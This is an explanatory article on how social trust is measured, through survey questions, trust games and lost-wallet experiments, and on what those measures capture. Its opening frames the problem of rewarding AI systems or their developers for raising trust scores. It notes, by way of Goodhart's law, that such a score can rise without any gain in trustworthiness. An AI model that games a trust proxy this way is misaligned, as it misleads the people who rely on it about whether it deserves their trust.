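# What goes wrong when AI systems are scored on survey-measured societal trust

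## Trust, trustworthiness and three ways of measuring them

Social trust is people's confidence in one another, including in people they have never met. Social scientists have studied it for decades because it tends to accompany things societies want, such as well-being, working markets and effective government. They measure it in three main ways. Survey interviewers ask whether most people can be trusted, experimenters watch what strangers do with money in simple games, and other researchers count social ties such as friendships and club memberships. More recently, technology companies and researchers have used or proposed trust scores to evaluate algorithms and AI systems, so that a developer, or the system itself, is rewarded when the score goes up. Whether anyone else benefits depends on the difference between trusting someone and being worth trusting, which people tend to blur in everyday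 talk.

### Trusting and being trustworthy

Trust is an attitude a person has towards someone they rely on, whereas trustworthiness is the other person's disposition to do what others rely on them to do, even when they could gain by cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists competence and commitment as clear conditions of trustworthiness. A kind surgeon who cannot operate lacks competence, and a skilled embezzler lacks commitment. Philosophers disagree over whether the commitment must also come from a particular motive, such as care for the person who trusts.

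The political theorist Russell Hardin wrote in 1993 that "Trust is a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X", in a passage that *What Do Survey Measures of Trust Actually Measure?* (Brehm and Savel, 2019) quotes at length. Someone may trust a neighbour to feed the cat but not to repair the brakes. Hardin called his theory of when such trust makes sense "encapsulated interest". In a passage from his 2002 book, reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, A trusts B because A thinks that B values their continuing relationship and so has B's own reasons to take A's interests seriously. On this account, trust rests on a belief about B's motives, and that belief can be false.

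Hardin's theory fits a shopkeeper and a regular customer better than it fits two strangers who will never meet again. The strangers have no relationship to protect, so if one honors the other's trust anyway, the reason must be something else, perhaps character or a social norm. Surveys about "most people" and anonymous laboratory games are meant to capture this kind of trust between strangers.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can greatly benefit those who deceive them. Her example is Bernard Madoff, the American financier to whom supposedly shrewd professionals entrusted billions before his fraud collapsed. Misplaced mistrust also does harm, as when parents who wrongly feared the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella left their own and other people's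 children at risk of measles. Warranted trust, meaning trust that matches the trustworthiness of the person or system trusted, avoids both mistakes. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill therefore rejects the usual goal of increasing trust: "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy.

Opinion polls are poorly suited to that aim. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures record attitudes towards whole categories of people. A patient who trusts doctors in general may reasonably distrust the one who treated her badly, and the poll does not record that judgement. Attitudes are easy to study because they need not follow the evidence, whereas trustworthiness is hard to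 study because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Trustworthiness also cannot be inferred from attitudes, since many people can be wrong about whom to trust.

Conversely, an institution can become more trustworthy without gaining trust. O'Neill notes that polls showed trust falling during two or three decades of stricter audit and accountability, which were meant to make institutions more trustworthy. She thinks some of those reforms created perverse incentives and made conduct worse. But even a reform that improves conduct may give the public no evidence it can use, so the institution's trust score can stay flat or fall.

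### The generalized-trust question

Generalized trust is the belief that people in general, including strangers, can be trusted. The standard survey question begins "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted" and then offers an alternative. The alternative and the answer format vary between surveys.

| Survey | The alternative | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (United States, since 1972) | "or that you can't be too careful in dealing with people?" | Choice of two; a separate 0 to 10 version in 2024 |
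| World Values Survey (since 1981) | "or that you need to be very careful in dealing with people?" | Choice of two |
| European Social Survey (since 2002) | "or that you can't be too careful in dealing with people?" | 0 to 10, with 10 the trusting end |

The questions in these rows differ in small ways. According to the General Social Survey's *trustnv* entry, which covers 2021, 2022 and 2024, interviewers recorded "depends" only when a telephone respondent volunteered it. The survey's *trppl* entry describes the newer 0 to 10 version, which brings the American survey closer to the European one.

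The item has more than one origin. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, credit it to the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann in 1948. Breyer (2015), in *Social Trust Scale (ESS)*, traces the European version to the sociologist Morris Rosenberg's 1956 misanthropy scale. Rosenberg's wording, which UBC Sauder's *Faith in People* preserves, attributed one opinion to "some people" and the other to "others", then asked how the respondent felt about it. Between 1948 and 1964, American pollsters used a simpler yes-or-no question, "Do you think most people can be trusted?" The social scientist Lane Kenworthy plots these early answers with the General Social Survey's on one chart, which shows a steep fall in trust between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. In the same years, the wording changed to offer caution as an alternative answer. Some respondents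 who would have said yes to the simpler question may well choose caution when an interviewer offers it, so the new wording could account for some of the apparent fall.

The alternative is also odd because it is not the opposite of trust. Someone who expects nineteen out of twenty strangers to be honest can still think it wise to be careful because of the twentieth.

Comparisons between countries need similar care. Breyer examined the 2012 European Social Survey, which had 54,673 respondents in 29 countries, and combined the trust item with two others, on whether people are fair and whether they are helpful. The average on the combined scale ran from 3.59 in Bulgaria to 6.83 in Denmark. Statistical tests suggested that the three items had much the same meaning across countries, but that high scores came more easily in some countries than in others. A Dane and a Bulgarian with the same underlying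 attitude might therefore give different numbers, so the gap of more than three points cannot all count as a difference in trust.

A deeper objection, based on Hardin's formula, is that the question does not tell respondents which people to think of (B) or what they would be trusting them to do (X). Hardin thought that hardly anyone trusts without such a qualification, apart from small children, lovers and the followers of charismatic leaders. *Measuring Trust* (Bauer and Freitag, 2018) therefore proposes replacing the single question with a set of more specific ones about what respondents expect in different situations. Brehm and Savel defend the general concept. They cite a 1996 survey of 2,517 adults in and around Philadelphia, who expressed fairly high trust in nearly all of fourteen groups and institutions, from family to the federal government. Brehm and Savel take this as a sign of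 a general inclination to trust, the "A trusts" part of the formula. They also concede that respondents' moods and their habit of repeating their previous answer distort the survey measures. In earlier work by Brehm, paying respondents one dollar to take part made them warmer towards political figures.

### The trust game

People's answers to pollsters may differ from their behaviour. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that Britons who said they distrusted companies and professionals still drank tap water and took prescribed medicines, even where they had alternatives. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by measuring trust with money at stake.

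*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the standard method. Two anonymous players each start with $10. The sender may pass some, all or none of it to the receiver, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. The receiver then decides how much of the tripled sum to return. The players play only once, and the procedure hides each person's choices even from the experimenters. This rules out reputation, contracts and punishment as reasons to behave well.

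Suppose the sender passes *x* dollars and the receiver returns a share *r* of the tripled sum. The sender finishes with 10 − *x* + 3*rx* dollars, which is more than the original $10 only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled sum. For example, if the sender passes $6, the receiver gets $18. If the receiver returns $6, the sender is back at $10. If the receiver returns $9, the sender ends with $13 and the receiver with $19, so both gain. But the receiver makes the most money by keeping all $18, and a sender who expects this will pass nothing. If both players care only about their own money, and know this about each other, the game ends with $10 each.

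Most people did not play it that way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a university summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 senders passed some money and that the average was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers whose senders passed more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the sender had passed. Senders lost about 50 cents on average, so roughly 30% of the tripled money came back, slightly less than the third that senders needed to break even. Later experiments had similar results. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a survey of the field by the economist Colin Camerer, who found that a return to trust of around zero "seems fairly robust".

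Researchers read the amount sent as trust and the share returned as trustworthiness. The share returned is the more secure measure, since a receiver in a one-shot game loses a dollar with every dollar returned. The amount sent is a looser measure, because a sender may also pass money out of a taste for risk or to be kind. Still, the game has a great advantage over the survey question because it measures each side of the relation separately, and the two measures can move independently. Berg and her colleagues ran a second version in which new players first read a report of how the earlier 32 pairs had behaved. The average amount sent rose by only 20 cents, to $5.36, while the average amount returned rose by about $1.80, to $6.46, so that senders now made an average profit of $1.10. An observer who watched only the senders would have seen almost no change. This evidence is suggestive at best,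 since the second version had 28 pairs and the difference in returns was significant only at the 10% level.

Whether the people who give the trusting answer in a survey also send more, or return more, is a matter for experiment.

### Social ties

Network indicators measure social connections, such as how many friendships cross the line between rich and poor or how many people belong to associations. The reasoning is that people who deal with one another regularly learn to cooperate, and that this carries over to their dealings with others. Political scientists often group such ties with generalized trust as "social capital", but the two are far from interchangeable. In the 2012 European data, Breyer found a correlation of 0.13 between the social trust scale and how often people did voluntary work, so either accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

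### Whose trust, and in whom

Researchers built all of these instruments to study trust among people, where Hardin's A and B are both human. With AI, the word "trust" also covers two other relations. In trust in AI, A is a person and B is an AI system or its maker. In an AI model's trust in others, the model is A, for instance when it answers the generalized-trust question or plays the sender in a trust game.

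The term "trust in AI" covers several kinds of trust. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) sorts the literature by who is trusting and what they trust. The trusters include users who choose to work with a system, people affected by its decisions whether or not they chose it, and the developers, buyers and regulators who control it. They may trust the technology, the organisation behind it, or the laws and oversight around both. All the trusters are people or institutions, so the scheme doesn't cover a model's own trust in others.

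The three relations can easily diverge. A shopping assistant might pay unknown sellers in advance on its user's behalf. The user may rely on it completely while believing that most people are dishonest. The assistant's readiness to pay shows how it treats sellers, but gives the user no reason to rely on the assistant.

### Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, as exam passes do for good teaching. A proxy becomes a target when someone is rewarded for raising it, as when a school's funding depends on its exam ranking. A constraint is a measure that must not fall below a set level while something else is maximized. For example, a school might have to keep its pass rate above 80% but gain nothing from raising it to 95%.

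Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. O'Neill described the mechanism in British public services without using the name. She said that even the people who devise performance indicators know the indicators are at best "surrogates for the real objectives". If one examination board sets easier papers, schools have reason to switch to it, even if its syllabus is worse. Hospitals can shorten their waiting lists by concentrating on quicker procedures, whatever the medical priorities. In both cases, the indicator can improve without anyone cheating.

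Trust indicators are open to the same treatment, because trust can be raised without changing trustworthiness. Suppose that both players in a trust game start with $10, the experimenter triples whatever the sender passes, and the receiver returns only a fifth of the tripled sum. A sender who passes $5 ends with $8, and the receiver ends with $22. Now suppose that someone whose pay depends on the average amount sent runs an advertising campaign that persuades senders to pass all $10. The indicator doubles, and the players' combined money rises from $30 to $40. But receivers still return only a fifth, so they are no more trustworthy than before, and each sender now ends with $6 while each receiver ends with $34.

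## The survey question tested against the trust game

Researchers can test what the generalized-trust question measures by comparing people's answers with how they play a trust game for money. Glaeser, Laibson, Scheinkman and Soutter (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, did this with Harvard undergraduates. Students who said that most people can be trusted were no more trusting with their own money than the others, but they returned more of the money others sent them. The question therefore seemed to measure trustworthiness rather than trust. Researchers have since made similar comparisons in several countries, with conflicting results.

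### The Harvard experiments

The four economists recruited students from Harvard's introductory economics course. Of the 258 students who filled in a long survey, 196 came back three or four weeks later to play the trust game. The sender started with $15. The game otherwise followed Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's, with three changes. The partners met beforehand and filled in a form together about their links, such as how many friends they had in common. The experimenters doubled the money passed instead of tripling it. And half of the receivers could make a non-binding promise to return at least as much as the sender passed.

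The amount passed was doubled, so a sender broke even when the receiver returned half of the doubled sum. Senders passed an average of $12.41, and receivers returned an average of $12.30. Of the 96 senders, 68 passed the full $15, which left little variation for a survey answer to explain.

In a second experiment, each student put a price on an envelope that contained $10 and was addressed to the student. An assistant would drop it in a public place such as Harvard Square, where a passer-by might send it on. The experimenters drew a sum at random. If the sum was higher than the student's price, the student received that sum. If it was lower, the assistant dropped the envelope. Students had no reason to give a false price, because it could only leave them with the option they valued less. Each student priced fifteen envelopes, which differed in where and when the assistant would drop them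 and in whether they had a seal and a stamp.

Students who gave the trusting answer to the standard question sent 22 cents more than students who chose caution. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate, was $1.02, so the difference is indistinguishable from zero. The trusting students also priced the envelopes 20 cents higher, a difference well within the range of chance. But as receivers, they returned 10.6 percentage points more of the money they held, with a standard error of 5.1 points. A receiver holding $30 would return about $3.20 more.

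The pattern was clearer when Glaeser and colleagues combined the question with two others from the General Social Survey, on whether people try to be fair and whether they try to be helpful. This index correlated at 0.34 with the money returned and −0.06 with the money sent. Asking students directly about their own trustworthiness did not help, as those who agreed more strongly with "I am trustworthy" returned slightly less, though the difference was not significant. The economists concluded that the way to learn whether someone is trustworthy is to "ask him if he trusts others".

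Other questions in the survey predicted sending better. An index of habits, based on how often students lent money, lent their possessions and left their door unlocked, had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent and 0.15 with the price of the envelopes. Of the twelve measures of attitudes, only two predicted sending, and both were statements about strangers. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. Two out of twelve could be luck, but the statements predicted sending only when the partners were strangers to each other, as they should if they measure something real.

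The contrast between sending and returning is not very firm for the single question. The 95% confidence interval around the 22 cents runs from about −$1.80 to $2.20. Relative to how much each behaviour varied among the students, a difference in sending as large as the one in returning would be about $1.80, which is inside that interval. The single question might therefore predict sending as well as it predicts returning, and a study of this size could have missed it. The gap between −0.06 and 0.34 on the three-question index is much less likely to be due to chance.

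The measure of trustworthiness also has a problem, because returning money is a sign of trustworthiness only if the receiver would gain by cheating, and a receiver who cheats a classmate may not gain. An earlier version of the paper, *What is Social Capital?* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 1999), models the receiver's choice. In the model, the receiver returns money until the loss of another dollar outweighs the benefit of returning it, which depends on both concern for the sender and the consequences of meeting the sender again. The results fit this model, since receivers returned more to partners they had known for longer. They also returned about 17 percentage points less to partners from another country. The senders in those pairs had passed almost as much as other senders, so their trust did not reflect how they were about to be treated.

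### Later tests in Germany, Britain and the United States

Harvard economics students who have just met their partner are an unusual group, so Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (*A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, 2002) added a trust game to a representative survey of German adults. Naef and Schupp (2009, also titled *Measuring Trust*) pooled several such surveys. Ermisch, Gambetta and colleagues (*Measuring people's trust*, 2009) sent interviewers with banknotes to British homes. Evans and Revelle (*Survey and behavioral measurements of interpersonal trust*, 2008) tested a new questionnaire on students at Northwestern University.

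| Study | Players | Survey measure | Link with sending | Link with returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaeser and colleagues | 196 students | Standard question; index of three questions | None found | Positive |
| Fehr and colleagues | 429 German adults | Statements about people and strangers | Positive (correlation 0.14) | None found |
| Naef and Schupp | 1,661 German senders | Four statements about people and strangers | Positive (correlation 0.12) | Senders only |
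| Ermisch and colleagues | 170 British senders, 84 receivers | Standard question | None found | Positive but not significant |
| Evans and Revelle | 90 students | New seven-item scale | Positive | Positive in one condition, none in another |

The first German result is nearly the opposite of the Harvard one. Both players started with €10, they never met, and the experimenters doubled money passed in either direction. People who agreed that others can be trusted, and who saw less need for caution with strangers, sent more. None of the trust measures came close to predicting how much receivers sent back.

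The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Fehr and colleagues did not ask the standard question, and their receivers were anonymous adults, not classmates who might see the sender again. Their game also doubled what receivers sent back, so a German receiver who gave up €1 gave the sender €2, whereas a Harvard receiver who returned $1 gave the sender $1. Some German receivers may have paid because it was a cheap way to be generous, whether or not they felt any duty to the sender.

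Fehr and colleagues also asked senders how much they expected to get back. When the analysis controlled for this expectation, the statements about people and strangers no longer significantly predicted sending. This is consistent with the statements measuring a belief about others that then guides the choice. Past habits of lending and leaving doors unlocked still predicted sending, so they seem to involve something besides the belief.

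Naef and Schupp had a much larger sample, but part of it came from a 2002 survey that used the same game, so the two German results are not independent. Their scale of trust in strangers correlated at 0.12 with the amount sent and at 0.23 with the average amount senders expected back. Trust in institutions and trust in friends, family and neighbours were almost unrelated to sending. They listed seven earlier studies in which the standard question failed to predict sending, including the Harvard one, and three in which it succeeded.

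The British experiment was the most direct test of the standard question. An interviewer handed each sender £10 in cash, which the sender could either keep or give up in full to a stranger. If the sender gave it up, the stranger received £40 and could either keep it all or pay back £22. Ermisch and colleagues did not let senders pass only part of the money, hoping to exclude small gifts and small bets. They also made clear to receivers what the sender was relying on them to do.

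Among senders who said that most people can be trusted, 43.1% handed over the £10, compared with 42.7% of those who said that one can't be too careful. Among receivers, 55% of those who gave the trusting answer paid back the £22, compared with 44% of those who gave the cautious one. That difference is in the same direction as at Harvard, but with fewer than forty people in each group, it could easily be chance. The British study therefore supports the finding that the question does not predict trusting behaviour, but leaves open whether the question is linked to trustworthiness.

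Receivers who described themselves as just getting by or in difficulty were also less likely to pay back the £22 than those who were comfortable. Ermisch and colleagues suggest that trustworthiness towards strangers may be a luxury that some people cannot afford. If so, trustworthiness does not depend only on character.

Evans and Revelle thought that earlier studies had failed to predict sending because a single question is a poor measure of a personality trait. Their trust scale asked how well statements such as "Retreat from others" and "Believe that most people would lie to get ahead" described the respondent. People who scored as more trusting sent more. When students played only the receiver, those who scored as more trusting also returned more, with a correlation of 0.41, while a separate scale of trustworthiness did not predict returning. When students played both roles, neither scale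 predicted returning.

This is weak support for the Harvard finding. Each condition had only about thirty students, the experimenters simulated the partner, and everyone received $10 whatever they chose, although the students did not know this while they played. The scale also measured much more than a view of other people. In a larger online sample, high scorers tended to be outgoing and to have few worries, so the study cannot show that the standard question would have worked the same way.

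### Individuals and countries

Most of these studies have no more than a few hundred players, which makes weak relationships hard to detect. *Measures of Interpersonal Trust* (Carlin, Love and Smith, 2017), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers 2,375 people in seven countries who had answered the standard question and played the sender in a trust game. The overall correlation was 0.11, ranging from 0.05 in Spain and in one American sample to 0.30 in Mexico. The question predicts sending, but on its own it accounts for only about 1% of the differences between people.

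Part of the weakness comes from noise. When researchers asked the same people in Spain and Colombia the question again seven months later, their first and second answers correlated at only about 0.44. Such random errors weaken the answer's correlation with anything else. If 0.44 is the question's reliability, dividing the observed correlation of 0.11 by the square root of 0.44 gives about 0.17, the corrected figure that Carlin and colleagues report. Game choices also vary from one occasion to the next, and correcting for that too would raise the figure to about 0.25. The relationship would still be modest, and anyone who uses the question in practice has only the uncorrected answers.

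The vagueness of the question also matters. In one wave of the Spanish survey, both the question and the game named the group respondents would be dealing with, such as people from Madrid or supporters of a particular party. The correlation between the two rose from 0.05 to 0.40. Carlin and colleagues attribute this to respondents having the same people in mind both times. Naming a rival party may also bring out the same dislike in both the answers and the game, so the 0.40 may partly measure hostility between groups.

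The OECD paper's main argument is that the survey question should be tested by comparing countries rather than individuals. Two Spaniards who disagree about whether most people can be trusted live among the same strangers, so their disagreement mostly reflects temperament or personal experience. But strangers may be more reliable in one country than in another, so differences between countries' answers should be informative. To test this, Carlin and colleagues matched 167 trust-game studies in 36 countries with national survey results. The correlation was 0.22 across studies and 0.29 across country averages.

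Those figures are higher than 0.11, but they are not conclusive. With only 36 countries, the correlation of 0.29 is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Many of the games used students, who may resemble students abroad more than their own compatriots. Both measures also tend to be higher in richer countries, so wealth could explain some of the correlation. The comparison also covers only the money senders passed, so it shows that people in high-scoring countries trust somewhat more in games but doesn't show whether they are trustworthy.

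### What the amount sent mixes together

The trust game has so far been the standard for judging the survey question, but a sender's choice depends on more than trust. The 1999 version of the Harvard paper lists three reasons why people differ in how much they send: their beliefs about others, their generosity, and their ability to get others to treat them well. It mentions appetite for risk as another possible reason but doesn't consider it further.

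The payoffs in the British game show how these motives can hide a person's beliefs. Let *p* be the chance, in the sender's view, that the receiver will pay back the £22. A sender who cares only about the average payoff hands over the £10 when 22*p* is greater than 10, which means when *p* is above about 45%. Now let *a* be the value that the sender puts on each pound the receiver gets, and let *b* be the hurt of being cheated, in pounds, on top of the lost money. The sender hands over the £10 when

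22*p* + *a*[18*p* + 40(1 − *p*)] − *b*(1 − *p*) > 10.

Suppose a generous sender values each pound the receiver gets at 10 pence, does not mind being cheated, and puts the chance of repayment at 40%. The left side comes to 11.9, so this sender hands over the money. A second sender puts the chance at 50% but does not care about the receiver's welfare and would feel betrayal as a further loss of £5. The left side comes to 8.5, so the second sender keeps the money despite having a better opinion of strangers.

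Naef and Schupp found evidence for each of these motives in the German data. People sent more if they expected more back, if they were readier to take risks, and if they volunteered more often, which served as a sign of selflessness. Expectations correlated most strongly with the amount sent, at 0.18 to 0.31 depending on the measure, compared with 0.13 for risk and 0.06 for volunteering.

In Britain, people's general willingness to take risks made no difference to whether they sent money, but their willingness to take risks in trusting strangers may have. Of those who rated themselves high on the latter, 55% sent the £10, compared with 38% of the rest, a difference just short of statistical significance. Respondents were also less willing to take risks with strangers than to take risks in general. Ermisch and colleagues suggest that this reflects an aversion to betrayal, in which losing money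 to a cheat feels worse than losing the same sum to bad luck.

Experimenters can separate these motives with extra versions of the game. If the receiver can't return anything, whatever the sender passes is a gift. If a lottery with the same odds replaces the receiver, nobody can betray the sender, so if senders become more willing to send money, that suggests that they fear betrayal. Without such comparisons, a large transfer is ambiguous, whether the sender is a person or a language model.

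This ambiguity is a partial defense of the survey question. If the answer records a belief, and how much people send depends on that belief as well as on their generosity, attitude to risk and fear of betrayal, then even a perfect measure of the belief would predict sending imperfectly. For the same reason, a rise in the average amount sent is poor evidence that people have come to think better of one another.

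### Loan repayments in Peru

*Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions* (Karlan, 2005) tested whether either half of the trust game predicts anything outside the game. Clients of FINCA, a non-profit lender in Ayacucho, Peru, played the game, and Karlan looked a year later at how they had managed their loans and savings. FINCA lent to groups of about thirty poor women with small businesses. Each woman had her own four-month loan but was also responsible for the others' debts.

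Both players started with three coins of one nuevo sol each, at a time when a poor trader earned four to eight soles a day. The sender could pass up to three coins, and the administrator doubled them. Of the 397 senders, 77% passed at least one. They lost slightly by doing so. Senders who passed one coin got 0.89 back on average, and those who passed all three got 2.53.

Receivers who returned a larger share were more likely to repay their loans over the following year, while senders who passed more saved less and had more trouble repaying. Karlan therefore doubts that sending measures trust and suggests it may show "merely a propensity to gamble". A willingness to risk coins at slightly unfavourable odds would fit with both low savings and missed payments.

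Senders also did not pass more to partners who went on to return a larger share, even though they knew who their partner was and, in three quarters of the pairs, both women belonged to the same lending group. Someone trying to predict which clients would repay would have learned something from the receivers' behavior, but would have been misled by treating the women who sent the most as the better borrowers.

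Karlan also asked the three General Social Survey questions, on trust, fairness and helpfulness. Women who gave more positive answers repaid more reliably and saved more. The repayment result is what one would expect if the answers reflect the respondent's own trustworthiness, as at Harvard. The savings result could instead reflect her trust in the other members. The group lent its members' savings out to one another and held them as security for everyone's loans, so a woman who saved with FINCA was relying on the others to repay.

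Repayment depends on luck and income as well as character. A woman whose stall is doing well finds it easier to repay, to save and perhaps to think well of other people. The Peruvian results show that survey answers can help predict who will repay, but not that good character is the reason.

### A belief, a trait of character, or both

There is fairly direct evidence that the question measures a belief about others. After the British senders had made their choice, Ermisch and colleagues asked those who had weighed up the odds to estimate their chances of getting the money back. Among those who thought their chances were below even, 28% had given the trusting answer in the survey, compared with 40% of those who thought they were even. The German link between trust statements and expected returns is further evidence of this. The answer also reflects willingness to take risks with strangers.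 Among British respondents with similar expectations, those more willing to take such risks were about twice as likely to say that most people can be trusted.

The case that the question measures the respondent's own character is weaker. It rests on one significant result from a small group of students, on the loan repayments in Peru, and on a British difference that could be due to chance. The German data count against it, although they come from different questions and a different game.

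The two readings are compatible, because people may use their own character as evidence about others. The false-consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how much others resemble oneself. Glaeser and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation of their result, in which a student who would repay a stranger answers the survey question by assuming that most people would too. Ermisch and colleagues describe this as inference from "a sample of 1". On this account, the answer is a belief about others that is sometimes also evidence about the respondent. How strong that evidence is would depend on what else the respondent knows about other people, which could partly explain why the link appears in some samples and not in others.

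The Harvard correlation between survey answers and repayment came from people whose answers nobody was trying to change. If a campaign to raise the score persuades people that strangers are honest, their new answers come from the campaign and not from their own conduct, so they no longer indicate that those people would repay.

A national average may be informative even when an individual answer is not. If people answer partly from experience of those around them and partly from their own inclinations, both should reflect how trustworthy the population is, and individual errors should tend to cancel out. Glaeser and colleagues suggested this, but they could not test it with students from one university. The OECD comparison could not test it either, because it measured only how much senders passed. A proper test needs a measure of honest behaviour across many countries, such as whether people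 return a stranger's lost wallet.

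## Lost wallets in 40 countries

The strongest evidence for the generalized-trust question comes from an experiment with lost wallets. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers handed more than 17,000 wallets to front-desk staff in 40 countries and recorded whether the staff contacted the owners. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) compared the results with national surveys. Staff were more likely to contact the owners in countries where more people say that most people can be trusted. Unlike the OECD comparison, this one includes a measure of honest behaviour.

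### The experiment

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants walked into banks, hotels, post offices, cultural buildings such as museums, and public offices such as police stations. They told the employee at the counter that they had found a wallet on the street around the corner, said they were in a hurry and asked the employee to take care of it. Then they left without giving their details or asking for a receipt. They did this with 17,303 wallets in 355 cities, usually about 400 wallets per country.

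Each wallet was a transparent card case that held a key, a grocery list and three business cards with a local man's name and email address. Some also held local currency worth $13.45, adjusted for purchasing power. The email address was different for each wallet, so the researchers knew which ones staff had reported. They counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

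The lost-wallet experiment comes close to measuring trustworthiness, because the owner depended on a stranger who could keep the money at little risk and, unlike a player in a trust game, did not know it was an experiment.

Staff reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15, and reporting rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain this, since security cameras and onlookers made no meaningful difference to the effect of money. Cohn and colleagues think keeping a fuller wallet feels more like theft. Staff also cared about the owner. They were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which only the owner could use.

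A wallet without money is a weaker test of trustworthiness, because an employee who ignores it only saves the trouble of writing an email. In practice, this hardly affects the comparison between countries, because those that reported more of the wallets without money also tended to report more of those with money (rank correlation 0.94). Average reporting rates by country ranged from 14% to 76%.

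Wallet reporting also correlates with other kinds of honesty, at least in the two countries with suitable local data. In the 2020 working-paper version of their survey comparison, Tannenbaum and colleagues scored American and Italian cities on dishonest behaviour. The American index combined signs of tax cheating with convictions of corrupt officials, and the Italian one included unpaid television licence fees and public spending that had produced too little infrastructure. Wallet reporting correlated with these indices at −0.37 across 24 American cities and −0.69 across 16 Italian ones. The American correlation could be due to chance, but the Italian one is unlikely to be.

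### How well surveys predicted the results

Answers to the generalized-trust question were available for 39 of the 40 countries. Staff in countries that scored one standard deviation higher reported about 9.5 percentage points more of the wallets they received, after controlling for the money in the wallet, the type of institution and the circumstances of each visit.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also estimated how much random error had weakened the relationship. In 30 countries, they had two near-identical measures of trust and two of wallet reporting, so they could check each measure against its pair. The correlation in those countries was 0.58 before correcting for error and 0.69 after. Even the uncorrected correlation means that trust accounts for about a third of the variation in reporting between countries, whereas individuals' answers barely predict how much they send in a trust game.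 But with only 30 countries, the uncorrected correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

Other survey measures did better or worse:

| Survey measure | What it asks | Extra wallets reported per standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a lost item | How likely a stranger is to return a small lost item | 10.7 |
| Generalized morality | Whether tolerance and respect are among the most important qualities for children to learn | 10.2 |
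| Generalized-trust question | Whether most people can be trusted | 9.5 |
| Universal moral values | How far respondents put fairness and rights above loyalty to their own group | 6.8 |
| Civic cooperation | Whether false benefit claims, fare dodging and bribe-taking are justifiable | 6.4 |
| Global Preferences Survey | Three separate measures: trust, returning favours, and altruism | None detected for any of the three |

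The first row is a useful benchmark because its survey question covers almost exactly the behaviour in the experiment. Hardin objected that the generalized-trust question doesn't specify whom respondents would be trusting or with what. If that is the problem, asking about a stranger and a lost item should work much better. It worked only slightly better, so the vagueness seems to matter little when researchers compare national averages, even though respondents differ in whom they count as "most people".

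### The trust question that failed

The Global Preferences Survey, a 2012 study of economic attitudes, measures trust by asking respondents to rate, from 0 to 10, how well the statement "I assume that people have only the best intentions" describes them. Its national averages did not predict wallet reporting in the 36 countries with data, even though the statement resembles the standard generalized-trust question. Other regressions in the paper imply a correlation close to zero for this statement, against about 0.6 for the standard question, so the small sample did not just hide a weak relationship.

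Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that the survey's designers chose the statement because it predicted how much senders pass in a trust game. Earlier studies, including those at Harvard and in Peru, had found little relationship between how much people send and how they answer the standard question. A statement chosen to predict sending may therefore be a poor measure of whether people are honest with someone else's property.

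That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The same survey's measures of altruism and of willingness to return favours also failed, even though they weren't chosen to predict sending. For all three measures, people describe themselves or say what they would do in an imaginary situation. People in some countries may answer more modestly than people in others, which could hide real differences in behaviour. The trust statement is also extreme, since someone can believe that nearly all strangers would return a wallet without assuming that people have *only* the best intentions.

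Two surveys can both report a national "trust" score, but only one of the scores may be related to honesty. A survey question that predicts one behaviour well may not predict another.

### Trust, wallets and national wealth

Economists care about trust partly because they think it helps countries prosper. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore tested whether adding wallet reporting to the survey question better predicts GDP per capita. The trust question alone accounted for 43% of the variation in GDP per capita, and adding wallet reporting raised that to 63%.

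The trust question also generally predicted less once the model included wallet reporting. In the first model, a country one standard deviation higher on trust had a GDP per capita about 59% higher. In the second, which compares countries with the same rate of wallet reporting, the difference was about 25%. With wallet reporting included, trust predicted almost nothing about productivity or the share of wrongly addressed foreign letters that a country's postal service sends back. It predicted more about the World Bank's ratings of government effectiveness, where its coefficient was slightly larger than the one for wallet reporting.

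The question is thus a decent proxy for honest behaviour, but the behaviour itself is more informative. National wealth also complicates the main result. The published coefficients imply that the logarithm of GDP per capita correlates at about 0.65 with trust and 0.76 with wallet reporting, while trust and wallet reporting correlate at about 0.60 with each other. From these three figures, one can work out how closely trust and wallet reporting would be related among countries of equal wealth:

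(0.60 − 0.65 × 0.76) / √[(1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.76²)] ≈ 0.2

With 39 countries, a correlation of 0.2 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who already knew how rich each country was might therefore learn little more from the trust question about how honest its people are.

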